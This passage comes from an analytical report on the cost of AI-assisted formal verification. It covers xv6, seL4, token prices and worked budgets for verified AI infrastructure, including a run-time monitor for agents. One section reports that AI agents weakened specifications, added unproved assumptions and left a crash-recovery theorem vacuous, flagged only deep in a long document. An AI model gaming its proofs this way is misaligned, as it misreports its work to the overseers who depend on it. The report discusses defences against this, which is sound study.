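| xv6, with agents | At most 0.9 | 0.14 | – |
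| seL4: proofs, specifications and tools | 20.5 | 2.4 | 17 |
| seL4: refinement proofs only | 11 | 1.3 | 9 |
| CertiKOS | 2 | 0.31 | 2 |

The saving looks far smaller when measured against CertiKOS, another multicore kernel, which its developers proved by hand. This comparison is rough because the CertiKOS figure may be too low, and because xv6 includes a file system and a much more detailed model of the hardware. But seL4 is the more labour-intensive baseline, so quoting only that comparison gives the larger saving.

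The two researchers also did much of the hard thinking. They planned the approach in detail, helped design the abstractions and typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. When they didn't fully understand a problem, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas and rewriting specifications without getting closer to a proof. Three parts of the project needed three attempts. A team with less experience might not have recognised when to stop an agent and restate the goal.

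Agents could sometimes help each other. One had been stuck for two days on the part of the kernel that keeps disk data in memory, so the researchers asked two more agents to review its design. The three passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then completed the proof in about two hours. Agents also repaired the proofs each time the kernel changed, typically in 35 minutes.

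xv6 is strong evidence against Heiser's broader prediction. He could reply that xv6 is a simple teaching system, without seL4's speed or its capabilities, and he has made that kind of objection to other kernels. That may account for part of the gap. But existing Unix code with several cores and a file system is hardly an easy target, and two people verified it within 18 months of his post.

### Why $3,000 is the wrong price

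Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus an unstated amount for cloud computers. A company paying per token would have spent much more. Claude processed 174.3 billion input tokens, but 171.8 billion of them were stored from earlier requests and so cost less to process.

Prices listed in two papers allow a rough conversion. *AIProver* (2026), a study of automated proof writing, lists rates for Claude Opus 5. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on old financial records, lists lower rates for Opus from October 2026.

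| xv6 usage | Tokens | At the Opus 5 rates | At the October rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 171.8 billion | $85,900 | $34,400 |
| Other input | 2.5 billion | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| Output | 0.24 billion | $5,900 | $4,700 |
| **Total** | | **$104,000** | **$49,000** |

This estimate assumes Opus did all the work, but a more capable model, Fable, led the larger tasks, and the cheaper Sonnet did some of the routine ones. The researchers had also lost the records of about 9% of their sessions. Even so, for a company without a generous subscription, $50,000 to $100,000 is a much safer starting point than $3,000. Fiducia's researcher paid $3,000 by the token, which helps explain why that money bought so much less.

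Adding labour to the computing bill gives a fairer comparison with seL4. At $244,000 a person-year, the 0.93 person-years spent on xv6 cost about $227,000. With $104,000 of computing, the total is $331,000, or about $50 a line. The 20.5 person-years for seL4's correctness proof and tools cost $5.0m at the same rate, or $575 a line. Per line, xv6 took about a seventeenth of the labour but cost about an eleventh of the money, because computing makes up almost a third of its total.

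Smaller jobs cost far less. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measures how many tokens agents use to fix real software problems. With one verifier, an agent used about 200,000 input tokens per attempt when it only had to fix the code, and about 438,000 when it also had to write a specification and a proof. Those 438,000 tokens would cost at most $2.20 at the Opus 5 rate. Adding the specification and proof roughly doubled the input, far less than the hundredfold increase in computing that Spiwack guessed. An estimator should measure the increase on a sample of the planned work, because neither multiple is likely to hold for a different kind of proof.

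### Proofs of a size nobody would write by hand

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. Both formulas use the same terms, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. Computers can find a determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that for the permanent, the number needed eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as the algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. The algebraic question had been open since 1979.

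Both companies also published versions that Lean has checked. Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), and OpenAI's has about 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). For comparison, the human-written seL4 proof was about 165,000 lines.

In August, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported an even larger example, a complete Lean proof of the theorem that Claude produced in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate, and includes about 533,000 supporting lemmas by Anthropic's count. Its length is already close to the tens of millions of lines in Matichuk's quadratic estimate for verifying 100,000 lines of code, so length alone is no longer a good reason to rule out such a project.

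But none of the accounts of these mathematical proofs gives enough information about labour and computing to calculate a saving. A mathematical theorem also usually has a short statement that experts agreed on long ago, whereas seL4's specifications are thousands of lines long and the team kept correcting them during the proofs. A buyer still has to read the statement that the checker accepted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that when OpenAI disproved another conjecture about computing time in October, its Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than its paper did.

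The F* group's examples are closer to commercial software. Its agents wrote a verified garbage collector for the OCaml language and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, and both work with existing software. The group doesn't report hours or dollars for either, so neither example shows how much labour the agents saved.

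### Measured savings, estimated savings and a range to use

A measured saving needs recorded effort for similar work both with and without AI. Only one of these cases comes close.

| Case | Effort without AI | Effort with AI | Reported or implied saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp: FrodoKEM | About 240 hours | 6 to 12 hours | 20 to 40 times | Measured roughly, once |
| Fiducia: one hard case | 2 days, using some of Claude's work | 4 days, unfinished | None | Recorded, but not a clean comparison |
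| Category Labs: fee proof | 4 person-weeks | Less than 1 | More than 4 times | Estimated; nobody repeated the proof |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich: xv6 | Never tried | At most 0.9 person-years | 2 to 17 times per line | Estimated from other kernels |
| Galois: 2009 paper | Never tried | Not recorded | Probably slower | The engineer's judgement in 2025 |
| He and colleagues: seL4 theorems | Not recorded | No human took part | 79.8% | Simulated |

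The ranges below are judgements based on these cases. They apply only to the labour of finding and writing proofs, supervised by people who know the tools. For example, the 11 person-years for seL4's refinement proofs would become 1.1 to 5.5. Computing, specification and review are extra, though the old records often mix the last two with proof work.

| Property to prove | Divide proof labour by | Reason |
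|---|---|---|
| Absence of run-time errors, using a solver | 5 to 20 | The top is Philipp's cautious figure. The bottom allows for a single comparison with a junior developer. |
| A theorem about a design or a mathematical model | 1 to 4 | Category Labs estimates a fourfold saving, but Claude failed to finish Fiducia's proof. |
| Functional correctness of a component or kernel | 2 to 10 | xv6 took about half as much labour per line as CertiKOS and a ninth as much as seL4's refinement proofs. |
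| Confidentiality, response times or a guarantee that the system eventually responds | 1, until a pilot shows more | None of these cases measures a saving, and the xv6 proof covers none of these properties. |

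## Costs that remain when proofs are cheap

AI can make proofs much cheaper without cutting the cost of a verified system by the same factor. Going by seL4's figures, a team that already has its tools and libraries would spend 13.7 person-years on such a system: 2.2 on development, 0.5 on specification and 11 on proof. If AI cut the proof labour 30-fold, the middle of the range Philipp reported for one encryption scheme, the 11 person-years would shrink to less than 0.4. The total would fall only to about 3.1, making the whole project 4.5 times cheaper.

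### How far the total can fall

**Saving = (D + S + P) ÷ (D/c + S + P/k)**

- D, S and P are the person-years of development, specification and proof without AI.
- k is the factor by which AI cuts proof labour.
- c is the factor by which AI cuts development labour, or 1 if it doesn't help.

| Assumption | Development | Specification | Proof | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.2 | 0.5 | 11 | 13.7 | – |
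| Proof 10 times cheaper | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Proof 30 times cheaper | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Proof free | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Proof 30 times and development 5 times cheaper | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| The same, but 2 person-years of "proof" were really specification work | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

A 30-fold cut in proof effort is generous for a kernel, where the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 10. But going from a 10-fold to a 30-fold cut saves only another 0.7 person-years, and eliminating proof effort entirely would save 0.4 more. A fivefold cut in development effort saves 1.8 person-years. The fivefold figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for seL4, because 2 of the 2.2 person-years of development went into the Haskell prototype, which included designing the kernel as well as coding.

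The formula leaves out the cost of computing, which is estimated at $50,000 to $100,000 for xv6. At $244,000 a person-year, that equals 0.2 to 0.4 person-years. Adding 0.4 person-years to the total of 3.1 lowers the saving from 4.5 to 3.9.

### Does specification become the bottleneck?

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from proof to specification. This seems inconsistent with seL4, where specifications took under 4% of the 13.7 person-years. Models also draft specifications very cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes them for C programs at an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes each. The paper contrasts this with a certificate parser whose specification and proof took people five months. However, the $0.62 covers only computing, not human review.

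The half person-year figure is misleading too. Klein and colleagues record three person-months for the executable specification, but that covers only setting up the translator. They count the Haskell prototype it was translated from as development. The team also kept revising both specifications during the proofs. The first refinement led to about 500 changes, about half of them bug fixes. The second led to 78 more, 34 of which added limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers.

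The 11 person-years of proof therefore also included validating the specification. Nobody recorded how long that took. If it took 2 person-years, and people still have to do it at their old speed, the saving in the table drops from 10.5 to 4.2.

Cheap proofs should make some of this validation cheaper. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification that they expected to be wrong, because the failed proof showed which cases they had missed. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, reports that an agent proved two of the benchmark's specifications contradictory. Other specifications were false because they omitted a condition, such as that two bitmasks must have the same length.

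A prover can expose contradictions and false statements in a specification, but not a specification that is consistent and true of the code yet isn't what anyone wanted. People also have to decide how to correct a faulty specification. On xv6, strengthening the specifications until they supported the `echo hello world` theorem took many rounds of about an hour each.

Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, describes an Anthropic experiment that shows how much it helps to know the right rule. The company tested its Mythos 5 model on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in a database, two compression libraries and an image library. When researchers told the model which rule the code broke, it found all 21 bugs using informal correctness proofs and 20 using ordinary code review. Without the rule, it found 8 using proofs and 11 using review.

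Models are getting better at working out the rule without hints. The older Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs this way, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. However, the set of bugs is small, and newer models have memorized some of the old bugs.

Tests of whether AI-written specifications match people's intent disagree sharply. In *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for coding tasks whose tests conflict with the written request, a specialist judged that all 30 sampled formalizations by Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were faithful. In *SWE-Proof*, AI auditors rejected a third to a half of the specifications that models wrote as a separate task, and close to two thirds of those that models wrote along with the code and proof. The SpecGuard sample contained only successful results, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the SWE-Proof rejections may also be false alarms. Until someone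 measures the error rate on a buyer's own kind of software, the budget should cover human review of every important statement.

What a proof is about matters even more than the model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clean specification, because the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding tokens. Keystone aims to prove that heavily optimized code computes that function. Such a proof would not show whether the model's answers could hurt someone.

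Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that AI can help people formalize what they want, but "we need to know what we want". Deciding what a kernel or compiler should do is a manageable expense, perhaps a few person-years. For a requirement like "never give harmful advice", people must agree on what counts as harm before anything can be proved, and none of the evidence here shows AI making that agreement cheaper to reach.

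### The Succinct experiment

Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalize the main theorems behind its tool VEIL in Lean, as Dalal describes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. VEIL adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems, so that someone can prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. The mathematical arguments supporting it were new, ran to 30 pages, and had not been peer-reviewed.

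The models wrote the proofs largely on their own, and the work revealed that one protocol had a slightly weaker form of zero-knowledge than the paper claimed. Most of the human labour went into the trusted base, here the definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations.

The errors that people had to catch were in the formal statements. Claude repeatedly got the order of "for every" and "there exists" wrong. Swapping them can turn "every lock has a key that opens it" into "one key opens every lock", a change that is easy to miss in a page of symbols. Claude also gave cheating provers too little information about earlier rounds, so the theorem covered weaker attackers than a real system would face.

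Succinct had Claude build an audit tool that shows each English theorem beside its Lean version. The team found most of the problems only after it had the tool, and Dalal recommends building one as early as possible. He also recommends writing the trusted base by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. For example, Claude couldn't come up with a good definition of an "interactive protocol", so people designed it.

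The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalization usually takes ten times as long. That suggests it went five to ten times faster than usual, but the tenfold figure is a rule of thumb, not a record of actual effort. Most of the remaining time went into statements and definitions, so faster proving alone would have saved little more.

### How much somebody has to read

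*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of trusting them. The xv6 project shows how much work trusting a proof can take. Its development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, most of which nobody needs to read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Rocq to trace which definitions give their shell theorem its meaning, and counted 4,627 lines. About 3,000 of these model the memory and devices, and about 1,600 define what the system may print. The theorem also depends on some 21,000 lines modelling the processor, and on the compiled programs and standard libraries.

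A reviewer who reads 50 lines of definitions an hour would need about 93 hours to read the 4,627 lines, which would cost roughly $13,000 at $244,000 a person-year. Including the processor model raises that to about 520 hours and $72,000. A second independent reviewer would double both figures. The reading speed is a guess, so a buyer should time someone on a sample first.

Extra proofs can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. An earlier, more general theorem about xv6 depended on 6,660 lines, because its statement used the project's specialist logic. The team then proved a consequence about the file system that depends on only 4,035 lines and none of that logic. Agents make such extra proofs easier to produce, so they can reduce the work of review even when they review nothing themselves.

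*Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for formalizing mathematics, takes a similar approach. People audit a small core of statements, while agents can add any number of intermediate lemmas. Other agents translate the formal statements back into ordinary language so reviewers don't need to know Lean. The paper still concludes that a strong guarantee of faithfulness generally requires a human audit.

### Bugs outside the proofs

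seL4's developers were still fixing serious bugs in 2026, in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs take on trust. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a critical bug on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with certain permissions could ask the kernel to carry out cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, which crashed the whole system. The bug affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. A less serious bug, in switching between programs, also affected verified configurations.

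The next release, seL4 17.0.0, followed an audit of this kind of code. According to the seL4 Foundation, the release focused on unverified configurations and on the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. It included security fixes, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. The fixes show that the audit was worth doing, but the announcement doesn't include the hours spent or Anthropic's method, so it can't be used to budget for a similar audit.

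AI agents built lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes described giving the code to a Claude agent for a weekend without revealing that it was verified. The agent ran more than 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

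AI is making it cheaper to find bugs in the trusted base. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the base is free of bugs, and maintainers still have to confirm and fix the bugs it finds. Checkers need auditing too. Antipov reports that Claude found more than a hundred correctness violations in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One had let dangerous memory reads through since 2020.

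### Models of hardware and the world

The official RISC-V processor model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used contained an error. In the model, if one processor core removed a page of memory from use while another was recording an access to it, the second core could write the page's old entry back and make the page available again. The researchers found the error when they couldn't complete a proof, and the model's developers confirmed it. A tool that translates the model into Lean also had a bug.

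They also checked the model against recorded results from an emulator and two RISC-V processor designs, using about 12,000 lines of test code written by AI agents. AI is therefore reducing the labour of testing hardware models, although the paper doesn't report the hours saved. The model also exposed a bug in xv6's start-up code, which left out a setting that the official specification requires. Testing had missed the bug because the emulator people had always used turned that setting on by default.

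This method needs something to compare the model with, and a team modelling a hospital has no reference hospital to test against. The cases here don't measure whether AI makes building or auditing such a model cheaper, so a budget should keep that work at full price.

### Agents that change what they have to prove

Like Spiwack's agent, the agents on xv6 sometimes made a proof easier by changing what they had to prove. They weakened a function's specification or redefined its terms until the proof proved almost nothing about the function. One changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it hadn't identified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the problem by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files the agents should not change. Dalal never caught Claude taking such shortcuts, but he had told it not to change definitions or statements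 without permission.

In the most worrying xv6 case, the theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had openly recorded this in a long project document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full. They learned of the problem near the end, when they asked whether they could archive the documents for finished projects.

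Some defences take little effort because a program can run them after every change. In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), an audit script checks that the original lemma hasn't changed and that the proof doesn't bypass it. The script has no correctness proof of its own, so it is one more thing to trust. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which two people or agents other than the author approve each statement before anyone writes its proof. A digital fingerprint then reveals any later change to the statement. The paper also describes Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that adds an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one. The registry's policy includes a warning that this isn't expert review.

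*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for empty theorems. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this test after a reviewer found such a contradiction in a theorem whose translation back into English had passed as faithful.

These checks catch changed statements, extra assumptions and some empty theorems. They wouldn't catch the weak attackers Claude defined, because the definition was consistent and no one had altered it. Automation is reducing the cost of policing agents, but people still have to do the harder part of the review.

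### Computing is a real cost

Cook makes one of the strongest claims about falling costs in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, where he concludes that the cost of formalizing a proof has dropped by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI took 17 hours to formalize its 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. Cook estimates that this would have taken 132,800 hours by hand, based on an old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and his assumption that a research page takes 20 times as long.

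But the 17 hours are elapsed time on a large computing system, while the 132,800 are hours of human labour. A reader commenting on the post put the computing bill at $1m to $2m, without giving a source. At $244,000 a person-year, Cook's estimate for human labour comes to about $18m. If both figures are roughly right, the computing cost 9 to 18 times less than the labour would have, which is still a large saving but far less than ten thousand times.

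Computing for proofs is also getting cheaper, as the two price estimates for xv6 showed. An agent later moved the entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original work needed, and the Lean version takes about a fifth of the time to check. But cheaper computing encourages teams to attempt larger proofs, so a budget should cap total spending as well as set a price per token.

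### The shortage of reviewers

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) says that few people can do formal verification productively at scale. AI is letting more people take part. Donaldson had never used Lean before an AI model helped him complete a sizeable proof in it. But he doesn't expect AI to produce more deep experts. He thinks people who can ask a model whenever they get stuck will progress faster at first but understand less in the long run.

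If he is right, the number of proofs needing review will grow faster than the number of people able to judge their statements. That would raise reviewers' pay, or lengthen the wait for them, even as the proofs get cheaper. If a team's agents change 1,000 lines of trusted definitions a week, a reviewer working at 50 lines an hour would need 20 hours to check them, or half a working week. A second reviewer would need another 20 hours.

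## Worked budgets for AI-related systems

The budgets below price labour at $400,000 a person-year. Klein's 2010 figures imply a loaded rate of $244,000, or about $370,000 today, because US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then. ARIA's cybersecurity awards suggest a higher rate. If a team of two gets £2.5m, a team of four gets £3.5m, and each team spends the full £1.6m on computing, about £370,000 is left for each person-year, or $480,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

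They cover three targets:

| Target | Property to prove | Code | Specification | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel | The code follows its specification, and no workload can read or change another's data without permission | 8,700 lines | 4,900 lines | seL4; xv6 for work with AI agents |
| Run-time monitor | Every action the monitor lets through satisfies the written rules | 3,000 lines | 1,500 lines | Security components in SPARK |
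| Core of a model server | Each user gets the output that the model's mathematical definition gives for that user's own prompt | 20,000 lines | 10,000 lines | seL4 |

For the kernel's specification, we use the length that *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives for seL4's. For the other two figures, we assume a specification half as long as the code, as Ironclad's was.

Each target has three budget cases. The first uses the rates of past projects whose proofs were written by hand. The second divides proof labour by 2 to 10, the range suggested earlier for functional correctness, and keeps design, specification and confidentiality at full cost. The third multiplies the second by 1.4 for overruns and adds five years of upkeep.

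The factor of ten makes sense only for seL4's rate, because dividing CertiKOS's much lower rate by ten would assume a saving that nobody has seen.

### An isolation kernel for AI workloads

Suppose a company runs AI agents for many customers on the same servers, and wants a proof that one customer's agent can't read or change another's data. It should first check whether seL4 meets its needs, because HACMS got a verified kernel at no cost by reusing seL4. One reason to build a new kernel would be to run it on several processor cores at once, which seL4's original proofs don't cover.

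The table shows labour in person-years. The low columns are for a team that can reuse existing tools and libraries, while the high columns include the 9 person-years that seL4's builders spent on theirs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a new proof framework for xv6 with agents, so the high AI column halves those 9 person-years too.

| Item | By hand, low | By hand, high | With AI, low | With AI, high |
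|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Specification | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refinement proofs | 11 | 11 | 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1 | 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Tools and libraries | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 |
| Two independent reviews of the specification | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Person-years** | **17.8** | **26.8** | **8.0** | **16.9** |
| Labour at $0.4m | $7.1m | $10.7m | $3.2m | $6.8m |
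| Computing | – | – | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| **Total** | **$7.1m** | **$10.7m** | **$3.3m** | **$6.9m** |

The review figure is based on two people each reading 4,900 lines at 50 lines an hour. The computing figure is the $50,000 to $100,000 estimated for xv6, scaled up by the number of lines.

Upkeep for a stable kernel in three configurations came to 1.3 person-years a year, or 0.9 if agents halve the repair work. The third case is then:

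- **Low:** 8.0 × 1.4 + 5 × 0.9 = 15.7 person-years, or $6.4m with computing
- **High:** 16.9 × 1.4 + 5 × 1.3 = 30.2 person-years, or $12.2m with computing

The top of this range is above the $10.7m for hand proof, but the hand-proof figure includes no overrun or upkeep. With an overrun of 1.4 and upkeep of 1.3 person-years a year, hand proof would take 31.4 to 44.0 person-years and cost $12.6m to $17.6m.

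Reusing seL4 would change the budget most, because it would remove nearly all of the initial effort. For a new kernel built with AI, the largest uncertainties are the tools (4.5 person-years) and the saving on refinement proofs (4.4). The security proofs matter almost as much. They make up half of the low AI estimate because no one has yet measured a saving on confidentiality proofs, so a pilot on those would be especially useful. For a kernel proved by hand, the favourable forecast of 8 person-years by Klein and colleagues, plus 4.1 for security, would give 12.1, well below the table's 17.8.

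The budget leaves out the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models. A GPU that can write directly to the server's memory could bypass the kernel's protections unless other hardware restricts it. Someone would have to model that hardware and prove that the kernel configures it correctly, and the seL4 record doesn't include a cost for that work.

### A run-time monitor

A run-time monitor sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses. For example, when the agent asks to transfer $5,000, the monitor checks the request against the rule for transfers and either forwards it or blocks it. The theorem is that every request the monitor forwards satisfies the rules. The agent must also have no other route to the bank, so the monitor needs something like the isolation kernel beneath it.

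This works for rules that people can state exactly, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted folders. If a rule relies on a language model to judge whether an email is harmful, the proof can show only that the monitor called the model and acted on its output.

The nearest precedents in size are two components Philipp describes, though neither is a monitor. A hash map (a data structure for looking things up) has 1,800 lines, and proving its functional correctness took 5,039 proof obligations. The SSH software has 3,800 lines but took only 1,190 obligations, because its proof covers only run-time errors. Functional correctness, the stronger property, therefore took about nine times as many obligations per line. Philipp's saving of 20 to 40 times came from a proof of the weaker kind, so it doesn't apply to this budget.

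The proof rates therefore come from CertiKOS (0.31 person-years per thousand lines), seL4 (1.3) and xv6 (0.14). The rate for design and coding, 0.25, comes from seL4.

| Item | By hand, low | By hand, high | With AI, low | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code | 3 × 0.25 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rules and specification | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Proof | 3 × 0.31 = 0.9 | 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 | 3 × 0.14 = 0.4 | 3.9 ÷ 2 = 2.0 |
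| **Person-years** | **1.9** | **5.7** | **1.4** | **3.8** |
| **Total at $0.4m** | **$0.8m** | **$2.3m** | **$0.6m** | **$1.5m** |

The low figure for specification is proportional to seL4's. The high figure is an assumption that allows two people six months to agree on the rules with the owners of each tool. Computing would add less than $50,000 at xv6's rate.

Rules change more often than kernels do. Suppose that each year the company makes 40 small rule changes (40 × 0.01 = 0.40 person-years), adds 12 tools (12 × 0.02 = 0.24 person-years) and changes the monitor's basic structure once. On seL4, a structural change took 17% of the earlier proof effort, which here means 0.07 to 0.34 person-years. Maintaining the proof tools takes another 0.25 to 0.5 person-years. Yearly upkeep is then 0.6 to 1.5 person-years, where the low figure assumes that agents halve the work on small rule changes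 and new tools.

- **Low:** 1.4 × 1.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 5.0 person-years, or $2.0m
- **High:** 3.8 × 1.4 + 5 × 1.5 = 12.8 person-years, or $5.1m

Upkeep makes up about 60% of both totals, so the rate of change matters more than the cost of the first proof. The company could reduce upkeep by proving a general rule engine once and keeping the spending limits in a data file. Changing a limit then wouldn't require a new proof, although someone would still have to check that the new limit is sensible.

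### A model-serving stack

vLLM is a widely used open-source program that runs language models for many users at once. Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), an automated report for investors, counted 785,645 lines of Python in April 2026, along with 32,103 lines of C++ and header files. It also counted 256,108 lines of tests. If the Python total includes the tests, about 562,000 lines of working code remain.

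The line count is more credible than the report's estimate that vLLM took about 18,500 hours to develop. To meet that estimate, the project's more than 2,000 contributors would have had to write an average of 42 lines of Python an hour and spend no time on anything else.

At seL4's rate, proving all 562,000 lines would take 562 × 1.3, or about 730 person-years and $290m. At CertiKOS's rate, the proof would take 174 person-years and $70m. If effort grew with the square of size, the proof would take 11 × (562 ÷ 8.7)², or about 46,000 person-years and $18bn. This range is too wide to budget from, so the buyer has to choose a smaller part to verify.

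It is unclear how small that part can be. Morph's company blog post *nano-vLLM* (2026) reports that a program of the same name reproduces vLLM's central ideas in 1,200 lines. At seL4's rate, proving 1,200 lines correct would take only 1.6 person-years. But *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of accelerator, the chips that run AI models. The budget below assumes that the core needed to schedule requests, manage memory and run one family of models is 20,000 lines, or 3.6% of the working code.

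Even for that core, the specification is difficult. The next token has an exact mathematical definition, but computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. The specification must either fix that order or define how much difference is acceptable. *Vosti* (2026), a project to specify, implement and verify deterministic inference, takes the first approach, judging by its title, and is probably the closest precedent for the property.

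seL4's tools were built for C, so both hand-proof columns include 9 person-years for tools that can handle Python and GPU code. The low columns assume that effort grows linearly with size, and the high columns that it grows with the square of the specification's length.

| Item | By hand, low | By hand, high | With AI, low | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign and code | 20 × 0.25 = 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
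| Specification | 0.5 × 10 ÷ 4.9 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proof | 20 × 1.3 = 26 | 11 × (10 ÷ 4.9)² = 46 | 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6 | 46 ÷ 2 = 23 |
| Tools and libraries | 9 | 9 | 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two independent reviews of the specification | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Person-years** | **41.0** | **61.0** | **13.3** | **33.7** |
| Labour at $0.4m | $16.4m | $24.4m | $5.3m | $13.5m |
| Computing | – | – | $0.1m | $0.9m |
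| **Total** | **$16.4m** | **$24.4m** | **$5.4m** | **$14.4m** |

Upkeep could cost more than all of this. Luu reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026 and aim for a release every two weeks. If changes fall evenly across the code, the core would receive about 68 a month, or 820 a year. Suppose 800 are local, 16 add independent features and 4 alter basic ones:

- Repairs for one configuration: 800 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.02 + 4 × 1 = 12.3 person-years a year
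- For three configurations, with agents halving the work: 12.3 × 1.6 ÷ 2 = 9.9
- With half a person-year of fixed work: 10.4

A company that lets its verified core fall behind and accepts only about one change a week would need 3.2 person-years a year, the figure estimated earlier for a kernel that changes weekly. The third case is then:

- **Low:** 13.3 × 1.4 + 5 × 3.2 = 34.6 person-years, or $14.0m with computing
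- **High:** 33.7 × 1.4 + 5 × 10.4 = 99.2 person-years, or $40.9m with computing

The estimate depends most on the number of lines to verify. The linear estimate for the whole of vLLM is about 470 times the one for nano-vLLM. Once the buyer has fixed the size of the core, the estimate depends mainly on how many of the developers' changes the core must accept.

### Cheaper ways to cover part of the stack

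Before paying for a proof, a buyer should check which known failures it would have prevented. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 929 bugs from five programs like vLLM and sorts them into 28 root causes. A buyer could take a sample of these bugs and mark the ones that the proposed theorem rules out. A proof that the output is right would still allow some serious failures. In May 2026 two faults in a vLLM release forced emergency fixes, and one of them only made a model slower.

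Run-time checks may be enough for some properties. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a checker for the key-value cache, the memory in which a server keeps intermediate results for each conversation. The checker covered all 29 past cache bugs in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and found 8 new safety violations without a false alarm. It slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Unlike a proof, it finds an error only when the error happens, and it checks the use of memory rather than the model's answers. But it works on the existing code, so developers don't have to rewrite 20,000 lines first.

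A compiler for AI accelerators may also be a better target than a server, because each pass can have its own proof. A compiler the size of CompCert would take about 6 person-years by hand, or $2.4m. Dividing that by 2 to 10 gives 0.6 to 3 person-years. Adding overruns and five years of upkeep at a stable kernel's rate raises the total to between 5.3 and 10.7 person-years, or $2.1m to $4.3m.

Those figures should be used with caution because an accelerator compiler works on large arrays of numbers and targets different chips. *TensorRight* (Arora et al., 2025) automates the verification of one part of such a compiler, the rewrite rules that replace one array calculation with an equivalent one. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents helped move CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The agents started from a finished compiler and its proofs, so the six weeks are a guide to how long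 porting takes, not how long it would take to verify a new compiler.

### Why a learned model has no price per line

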